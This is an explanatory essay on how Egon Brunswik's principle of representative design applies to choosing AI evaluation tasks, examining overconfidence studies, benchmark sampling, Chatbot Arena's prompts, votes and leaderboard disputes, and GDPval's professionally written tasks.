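# Brunswik's representative design and the sampling of AI evaluation tasks from real use

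## Brunswik's representative design and how tests choose their tasks

Representative design is the rule that researchers should sample the situations in an experiment from the whole population of situations they want to draw conclusions about. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who trained in Vienna and later taught at Berkeley, developed the rule in the 1940s and 1950s, but few of his colleagues adopted it.

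The problem he described has returned in the testing of AI models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and readers use the scores to judge how the models will do on other tasks. Whether this is justified depends on where the benchmark tasks came from. Benchmark designers mostly write the tasks themselves or take them from exams and older benchmarks. Some recent projects draw on real use or real work instead. Chatbot Arena collects prompts and votes from volunteer users, GDPval has professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, and other evaluations start from logs of people's conversations with AI systems.

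### The double standard

Brunswik's colleagues chose the people in their experiments carefully so that their results would hold for people in general, but they chose the situations by convenience and generalized over those too. Brunswik called this a double standard. His student Kenneth Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives the example of studies of how well people judge character. A researcher would have 50 to several hundred people rate the traits of a single person, then publish a conclusion about people's ability to judge others in general.

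Brunswik criticized systematic design, the usual experimental method, in which the researcher deliberately varies one or a few variables and holds the rest constant. The method is good at establishing causes, but, as Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004), it can change how variables are correlated in ordinary life. For example, when observers judge the size of objects at a fixed distance, a larger object always casts a larger image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell whether observers are responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. A factorial design, which combines every level of one variable with every level of another, separates the two, but it also removes the natural correlations and may include combinations that never occur outside the laboratory. Brunswik thought experimenters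 had little basis for telling whether a given experiment was typical or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

Brunswik's own study of size perception, published in 1944, shows the alternative. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a graduate student through her day. He stopped her at random moments and asked which object or stretch of space was most conspicuous to her and how big it was. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe one such moment on the Berkeley campus, when she picked a second-floor window and estimated its size at three and a half feet. The experimenter then made his own estimate as a control and measured the object and its distance. He did this in 180 situations, on the street, in the laboratory and at home. Hoffrage and Hertwig contrast this with a vision experiment from the 1980s in which Hoffrage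 himself, then an undergraduate, rested his chin on a support and compared white squares that flashed up in a dark box.

The target population, which Brunswik called the reference class, is the full set of situations or tasks the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The sampling frame is the list or stream from which the researcher draws the sample. In the 1944 study, the target population was roughly every occasion on which the student saw the size of something, and the frame was the parts of four weeks when someone was following her. Brunswik conceded that he had not defined the population precisely. He had also reversed the double standard by using 180 situations and only one observer.

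### Three routes, and a substitute

Brunswik named three ways to get a representative set of situations. He preferred random sampling from a defined population, with an equal chance for every member and a sample large enough to be reliable. The next option was canvassing, in which the researcher fills strata or quotas, or uses whatever situations are available. He thought this gave only a "primitive type of coverage of the ecology". The third was to cover the whole population, which he doubted anyone could do.

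Hammond later proposed a substitute for when sampling real situations is too hard. The researcher measures the statistical properties of real situations and constructs artificial cases with the same properties. These include how many cues a situation offers, how each cue's values are distributed, how the cues correlate with one another, and how well each predicts the outcome. Hammond and colleagues did this in 1987 with 21 highway engineers, who judged the safety of 40 roads. The researchers took most of the ten cues, such as lane width, from highway department records and the rest from videotape, and presented them to the engineers as film, bar graphs or formulas.

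Few researchers have kept to that standard. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies by Brunswik's followers that used constructed cases. In 33, the researchers combined the cues factorially, which sets every correlation between cues to zero, and only three studies kept the combinations representative. None of the 33 removed the unrealistic cases. AI test sets of invented prompts run the same risk, since the prompts' content can be realistic even when their mix is not.

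### When the choice of items changes the finding

The best evidence that sampling matters comes from research on overconfidence. In the standard experiment, people answer questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are. Only about 80% of the answers they call 100% certain are right. Psychologists long saw this as a flaw in human reasoning.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed in 1991 that much of the apparent overconfidence came from the choice of questions. People answer from cues, such as that a city with a very busy airport is probably large. The cue is right most of the time, and people have a fair sense of how often. But it fails for Atlanta, which has a very busy airport but had fewer people than Baltimore. An experimenter who likes such questions will collect too many on which the cue fails. Respondents then look overconfident,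 even though their confidence matches how often the cue works outside the experiment. To test this, the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random. Respondents got 71.7% right, with a mean confidence of 70.8%. On a selected set of questions, they got 52.9% right with a mean confidence of 66.7%, an excess of 13.8 points.

Hoffrage took part in that experiment and in both reviews that report it here, so the independent evidence counts for more. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) gathered 130 data sets. Overconfidence averaged 9% in the 95 sets with selected questions and 1% in the 35 with representative ones (each ±2 points). Critics of the 1991 result had pointed out that selected questions are also harder, and that hard questions produce overconfidence however they are chosen. The difference remained when Juslin and colleagues controlled statistically for difficulty.

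Results are mixed in a separate line of research on how people weigh cues when they make judgments, such as how much bail to set. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared these "judgment policies" under representative and unrepresentative conditions. The two most rigorous tested the same people in both conditions. In one, livestock experts appeared to use nine to eleven cues when they rated 64 invented pigs on paper and fewer than three when they rated photographs of real pigs. However, there were only eight photographs, too few for a regression to pick out many cues. In the other, business students choosing cars weighted two cues differently between conditions, but the policies from both conditions predicted their other choices equally well. Of the remaining seven studies, four found a difference and three did not. Sampling can therefore change a finding but does not always,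 and nobody can tell in advance from the selected items alone whether it will.

### The same problem in AI benchmarks

For an AI model the argument takes a simple form. Call the distribution of tasks in actual use P and the distribution of tasks in the benchmark Q. If tasks fall into kinds k, and the model's average score on kind k is s(k), then

wanted score = Σ P(k) · s(k)  
reported score = Σ Q(k) · s(k)

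A model's average score on a benchmark matches its average in real use if the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as real use, or if the model does equally well on every task. Otherwise the benchmark's mix of tasks affects the score, and it can even reverse a ranking. If, for example, model A scores 0.9 on coding and 0.6 on writing, and model B scores 0.8 on both, A has the higher average only when coding makes up more than two-thirds of the tasks.

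| Share of coding items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Neither model changes between the rows. Anyone who knows the real mix of tasks can correct the average by weighting each kind of task by its share of use. But weighting cannot supply a score for a kind of task that the benchmark omits, and it relies on the benchmark's coding items resembling the coding that people ask for.

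Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a version of this for difficulty instead of subject matter. They measure how far, on average, a benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the wanted distribution. If the gap between two models changes only gradually with difficulty, that distance limits how much the benchmark can distort the gap, so the benchmark cannot reverse a large enough true gap. In 10 of 25 popular benchmarks, the distance from an even spread of difficulty was at least a tenth of the scale. They use an even spread as the default when the real distribution is unknown, so these distances do not measure how far the benchmarks are from actual use.

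For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Designers wrote at least some new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from other benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated items with a language model for 31.2%, and many combined these methods. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any part of the set, and 7.0% used it as the only method, while 12.3% relied wholly on datasets that happened to be available.

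Even the 17.1% overstates how common representative design is, because the reviewers counted any random draw from a defined space of tasks, and that space could be a collection of scientific papers with no link to what users ask. When two reviewers coded the same article, they also agreed only moderately. Still, the review gives a good example of the problem with choosing tasks for convenience. Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The type of problem and the ease of the arithmetic are therefore tied variables in Brunswik's sense, and a model's score on these questions would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

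Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared what benchmarks test with how people use AI. They started from a dataset in which Anthropic had matched over four million prompts to its Claude model with entries in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of all use. Miller and Tang sorted these tasks by hand into six overlapping capabilities, then looked for each capability in about twenty benchmarks that AI companies cite in their releases. According to the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, 65.1% of the use involved technical assistance and 58.9% involved reviewing somebody's work. None of the benchmarks tested reviewing work. The percentages are uncertain, since two people assigned the labels from task descriptions without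 seeing the prompts, and the data cover only one company's users. But these limitations don't as easily explain why no benchmark tested such a common request.

Benchmark tasks also match the distribution of employment poorly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto US occupations and found the tasks concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%. They attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check.

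### Brunswik's name in AI research

AI researchers usually cite Brunswik for the term "ecological validity" rather than for representative design. Brunswik used the term to mean how well a cue predicts the thing it signals. For example, among the fifty largest US cities, having a busy airport correctly predicts which of two cities is larger 60% of the time. Today most people use the term to mean how closely a test resembles real conditions. Hammond regarded this newer usage as a corruption, and found it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed representative design were now demanding something like it under the wrong name.

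Malaviya's dissertation, *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), cites Brunswik for ecological validity and uses the term to mean that results should carry over to real contexts. The *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) gives Brunswik's definition in one sentence and the modern one in the next, as if they were the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies language models as judges using Brunswik's lens model, an account of how a judge infers a hidden fact from imperfect cues. None of the three cites Brunswik for his sampling rule. Treating Chatbot Arena, GDPval and tests built from conversation logs as applications of representative design is therefore an interpretation based on the similarity of the methods.

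### Objections and replies

The hardest objection is that nobody can say exactly what the target population is. Hoffrage and Hertwig provide evidence for this objection, although they favor representative design. Austrian students compared randomly drawn pairs of US cities. When the draw covered cities of more than 200,000 people, the students were right 72.3% of the time with 70.7% confidence. When it covered only cities above 400,000, they were right 61.5% of the time with 73.6% confidence. Both draws were random, but the students were overconfident only in the second, by 12 points. Each group had only ten students, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. Calling a sample random means little until the researcher specifies the population it was drawn from.

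Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they have no general solution. They suggest using small, complete populations, such as all African states, or using newspapers and other records to measure how often people encounter each item. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Representative design*, argue that researchers must define the population first. This does not make the population easier to choose, but it lets readers dispute the choice. A benchmark with no stated population has the same problem, but it is harder to see.

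A more ordinary complaint is that the method is hard to carry out, and the record supports it. Brunswik called it a "formidable task in practice". Dhami and colleagues found that, of 32 studies by his followers that used real cases, only 12 reported drawing the cases at random, and another 12 did not report how they had chosen them. The usual reply is that technology will make the method easier. In 1998, Hammond pointed to recorded weather radar and medical displays, which a researcher can replay to forecasters or doctors. This reply is stronger for AI systems than it was for psychology, because people type their requests into a computer and the service can keep them, so researchers can collect tasks without following a student around for four weeks.

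In 1969 Mats Björkman objected to the aim of making samples mirror the world. He wanted them tilted towards the aspects of the world that matter most for people's adaptation to it. Dhami and colleagues answer that this dilutes Brunswik's idea. For AI safety, though, arithmetic supports Björkman's point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no harmful answers should reassure anyone. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, 138 clean answers are enough to halve the odds that it is the true rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean answers will not halve those odds. A faithful sample of everyday use would provide almost no evidence about a harm that rare, so testers have to go looking for it.

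Selected items also separate candidates that perform alike on ordinary items. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) studied which of eight strategies people use to pick the most profitable of four companies. With randomly drawn companies, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time, so the data could hardly be used to distinguish them. With companies selected to split the strategies, agreement fell to 50%. But the selected sets understated how well the strategies describe behaviour. On average, the strategies predicted 81% of choices in the random sets and 51% in the selected ones. Similarly, a benchmark made only of hard problems may rank strong models correctly on those problems but badly misstate how often they fail an ordinary user.

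A test that overrepresents some kinds of tasks can measure performance on them more precisely and still estimate the overall average in real use, if the tester knows how much they are overrepresented. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of use and a tester, following Björkman, makes them 20% of the test. The tester can report the medical results separately, using ten times as many items as a proportional sample of the same size would contain. To compute the overall average, the tester can then give each medical item a tenth of its weight and the other items correspondingly more. But the tester needs a record of what people actually ask to get the 2% figure, because a judgment of importance does not supply it.

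## Prompts and votes from the users of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare language models for free. Its visitors write the test questions and judge the answers, so nobody has to design a test set. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the organization LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Leading AI developers cite its leaderboard, which makes it a useful case for studying what happens when users supply the tasks.

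### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions, then votes for one of the models, calls a tie, or marks both answers as bad. Each comparison is called a battle. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation. This anonymity is one reason *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study how people's standards change.

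The simplest score would be each model's share of wins, but that would flatter a model that met weak opponents. In the organizers' own account of the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each contestant one strength, ξ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

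A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models don't have to be compared directly, because their results against shared opponents are enough to place both on the same scale.

The leaderboard converts the strengths to the scale of Elo chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of battles, ignoring ties. The leading models are much closer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max 22nd with 1480. By the formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 54% of battles between the two. With gaps this small, a modest change in the mix of prompts or voters could reorder much of the table.

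### Who asks, and what they ask

By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English.

To check whether the prompts reflected real use, the researchers grouped them by topic. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the prompts into 600 clusters, which GPT-4-Turbo labeled. The largest cluster, on word play, held only 1% of the prompts. Others covered poetry, recipes, databases and medical questions.

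The analysis shows that the prompts are varied, but not that they are representative. All 600 topics could be present in the wrong proportions, and the researchers had no outside record of use to compare them with.

The sampling frame consists of the prompts that visitors choose to type into battles. LMArena's organizers wrote in an early *Chatbot Arena Policy* that they believed an open site would attract users who reflect the wider public. Chiang and colleagues instead expected mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and warned that a chat website might not reflect specialized or commercial use.

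The French government runs a similar site, and its developers describe the same problem in *compar:IA* (2026). Their volunteers are disproportionately people already interested in AI. They write that visitors to such sites may submit shorter, simpler prompts to test a model rather than to get something done. They also suspect that their publicity encouraged too many questions about French culture.

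The organizers have released several sets of real prompts, some with votes and one, LMSYS-Chat-1M, without them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues point to a release of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. They also studied 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena sent to models from Cohere, an AI company, between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, a fifth of each month's prompts were exact or close repeats. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Some of these are probably greetings, but people seldom phrase their own tasks exactly as a stranger did, so the repeats are also consistent with users trying out stock test questions. The site's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt excludes most work on long documents.

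The mix of languages also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Chinese was 5% to 7% in 2023, jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The timing suggests that the Arena's choice of rankings to publish affects who votes.

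### What a vote measures

A request for a poem or an email may have no correct answer, and the person who made it is a good judge of the result. But a visitor who asks a medical question may not be able to tell which answer is right. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which reviews research on leaderboards, concludes that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful, and that the votes only weakly reflect factual correctness, honesty and safety.

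To compare the votes with expert judgments, Chiang and colleagues took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers blind and check facts with a search engine. Arena users agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

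Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. Visitors preferred it in 76% to 81% of battles, and the experts in about 83% to 89%. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading the answers would still agree 67% to 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The comparison provides little evidence about whether visitors can distinguish two nearly equal models, which they now need to do at the top of the leaderboard.

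### Arena-Hard keeps the prompts that separate models

Many Arena prompts reveal little about which model is better. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a language model compare GPT-4's answers with those of the weaker Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations, which both models handled well. A developer who wants to rank models cheaply has good reason to keep the programming prompts and drop the ones about films.

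Arena-Hard is a fixed benchmark that follows this logic. Its makers chose 500 difficult English prompts from the Arena, using criteria such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving, and replaced human voters with a language model. Singh and colleagues report that its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's human rankings.

That makes it a useful substitute for the leaderboard. But it no longer represents the Arena's visitors, because it leaves out their easy requests and everything not in English. GPT-4's lead over Llama would look much larger on such a test than it would to someone who mostly wants film recommendations. Although users wrote all the prompts, the test's designers chose the mix, as experimenters do in what Brunswik called systematic design.

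### Which scores reach the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed audit of the Arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience submitting models prompted the study. Arena also has a stake, because it sells evaluations to AI developers. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

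Some of the criticisms concern which scores the Arena publishes, and would apply even if its prompts matched real use perfectly. The main one is that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their scores, and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By this approximate method, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

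Publishing the best of N scores biases the result upward because every score contains some luck. Even if all N variants are equally good, their scores will differ because each is tested with different prompts, voters and opponents, and the highest score will usually belong to a variant that was lucky.

The size of the bias depends on how much the scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Testing more variants cannot reduce the expected gain, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would then require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants would require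 about 27. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives no figure for the gain, and neither do the slides by Singh and colleagues.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. The organizers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best variant. The objection to the 100-point figure is sound, but 11 points still matter when the leaders are so close. In the September 2026 table, an extra 11 points would have raised the eighth-placed model to the second's score.

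Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a difference in quality. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained 17 points by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

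The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favored large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that the option was open to any developer. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this.

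### Training on the Arena's prompts

Other criticisms concern the sample of tasks. A company that serves its own model to the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model and can learn what visitors ask. The number of prompts varies widely between companies. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%.

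LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share at 40.9%. The paper's current text largely resolves this dispute by giving separate shares for fully open-source models (8.9%) and models whose developers release only the trained weights (29.7%), which add up to 38.6%.

Unequal exposure need not bias the scores, because the organizers can give less weight to votes on pairs shown more often. But it gives some companies more data to train on. To estimate the effect of this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice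 test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. The high correlation between the two rankings does not fully resolve this objection, because training on Arena data could improve a model's scores from the automated judge more than its votes from people.

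Whether such training is a fault depends on how representative the prompts are. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the organizers called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. If Arena visitors made the same requests in the same proportions as everyone else, and judged answers the same way, a model trained on their data would also serve everyone else better. To the extent they differ, the model's score will rise faster than its usefulness. The MMLU result cannot show how much they differ, because few people use AI to answer multiple-choice exams. A better test would compare the three copies on a separate sample of everyday requests.

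A developer can tailor a model to the voters' preferences, as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model customized for human preference, which reached second place. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

Changes in the prompts also cause a problem when the Arena retires models. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts users sent before it was retired. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. As battles shifted from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking.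 The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a single strength, so it cannot represent a model that is strong on one kind of task and weak on another.

### Changes by late 2026

Arena still allows developers to test model variants privately. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, and Arena shares their results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three.

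Arena now marks a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the mark once enough fresh votes have arrived. LMArena had originally planned to mark scores only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, another 3,000 votes should roughly halve the error. But fresh votes don't remove the advantage of having picked the variant that best suits Arena's visitors.

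Other changes make the rankings easier to check. Arena keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown the best and worst rank each model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores, so readers can see when two models are effectively tied. However, Arena has become less specific about sharing data. In its 2025 policy it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its current policy it mentions only "a fraction of the data".

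The biggest change to the sample of tasks came in 2026. Arena explains in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that it has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles since March and has counted the votes since May. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, involve more coding, and follow an earlier conversation. They probably resemble everyday use more closely, since the visitors had opened a chat instead of a battle, though these are still people who chose to visit Arena. The votes also showed two new biases, as visitors favored the answer on the left and answers from models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model to keep these effects out of the scores.

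Arena has also begun to measure more than preference. In June it opened a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Its scores draw on users' behavior, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or have to correct the agent. In July, Arena (2026) introduced rankings that consider factual accuracy as well as votes.

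## GDPval and tasks written by working professionals

GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), is a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI chose occupations from the US economy by rule and paid experienced people in them to write tasks based on their own jobs, whereas Chatbot Arena takes whatever its visitors type.

The target population of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is paid work, whether or not anyone uses AI for it yet. The paper argues that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, so figures on present use lag behind what the models can do.

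### From the economy to 44 occupations

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together they produce about 76% of GDP. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers. Within each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, which is roughly the number of workers times their average pay. Retail contributed only four, so there are 44 occupations in total, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

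To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers used the task lists in O\*NET, the Labor Department's database, which also has survey ratings of how often workers do each task, how important it is and how relevant it is to the job. GPT-4o labeled each task digital or not, and the researchers weighted the tasks by the average of the three ratings, each divided by its maximum:

task weight = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

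An occupation qualified for GDPval if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this threshold as a starting point. Registered nurses and police supervisors both qualified. Up to 40% of a qualifying job can therefore be physical work, which GDPval omits. Its nursing tasks involve documents such as care plans, so a high score on them is not evidence about bedside care.

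### How professionals write a task

The task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI looked for a record of promotion and management, and accepted about a tenth of applicants. Most of the writers were based in the United States, Britain or Canada, according to the version of Patwardhan and colleagues' paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

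Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable. OpenAI's models flagged drafts that did not fit the occupation, did not mainly involve computer work, or looked too simple. Human reviewers then checked that each task was realistic and that another professional could complete it. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation. The median public task takes a professional five hours.

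In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval*, the model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. It is asked to make a PDF manual that shows the other concierges how to book these stays. The manual should be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print and screen. One Word file lists the steps and another supplies screenshots. A grader then compares the model's manual with one made by a professional and explains the choice in writing. Someone writing such a manual at work would first have to find out the steps, but here the model is given them, which leaves mostly organizing and formatting.

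### Strata without a random draw

In Brunswik's terms, the occupations are strata and the method is canvassing. A fixed rule selects the occupations, and anyone with the government data can reapply it. But within each occupation, professionals choose which tasks to write and reviewers choose which to keep. Nobody draws tasks at random from a record of what, say, accountants did last month. People who look back over a career for a good test task may well pick a distinctive project over the work they do most weeks.

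Professionals rated how representative each task was of their occupation, and the average rating was 4.43 out of 5. This is good evidence that the individual tasks resemble real work, but it does not show that the mix of tasks matches the mix in the occupation, since 30 realistic tasks could all come from the same small part of a job.

The comparison with O\*NET has the same limit. The public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities and 25 of its 35 skills, but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. OpenAI's statement that GDPval covers most work activities therefore depends on using very broad categories. An activity also counts as covered if just one test task involves it, however many hours workers spend on that activity. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead derived more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET's lists and collected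 over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Their sampling frame is easier to inspect, though they kept only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

### How often a task occurs and what it is worth

Every occupation has the same number of tasks in GDPval, although the occupations differ enormously in size. From the pay figures in the 2025 paper, the shares work out as follows:

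| Occupation | Share of the 44 occupations' pay | Share of GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 16% | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | 11% | 2.3% |
| Software developers | 8% | 2.3% |
| Concierges | 0.06% | 2.3% |

A reader could weight each occupation's result by its pay. With the public set, however, five management tasks would determine 16% of the total.

The problem is harder to correct within an occupation. The economic weight of a kind of task is how often people do it, multiplied by the hours it takes and the hourly wage. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied estimated hours by estimated wages to get a dollar value for each task, with a median of $147 and a maximum of $32,029 in the full set. They did not estimate how often each task occurs. They used O\*NET's frequency ratings to select occupations, but not to decide how many test tasks of each kind to include.

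Suppose a customer service representative answers 40 five-minute queries a day and writes one eight-hour report a month. The report is worth 96 times as much as a single query. But over 20 working days the queries take about 67 hours, so the employer pays about eight times as much for the queries as for the report. GDPval's writers could well submit the report, while the automated screen would flag a five-minute query as too simple. GDPval scores therefore apply best to substantial, separate pieces of work, which may be a small part of what an employer pays for.

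### Grading by professionals

The graders worked in the same occupation as the task writer. They saw the request, the reference files and unlabeled deliverables from people and models, and they ranked the deliverables. In the first evaluation, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. The graders had far more knowledge and time than a typical Arena voter. But the comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

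Two professionals grading the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Chance agreement would be about 50% if the model and the human won equally often, so the judgments contain information, but the professionals often disagree. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. The five-point difference is about a quarter of the professionals' 21-point margin over chance. The automated grader agreed with them least on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not recommend it as a full substitute.

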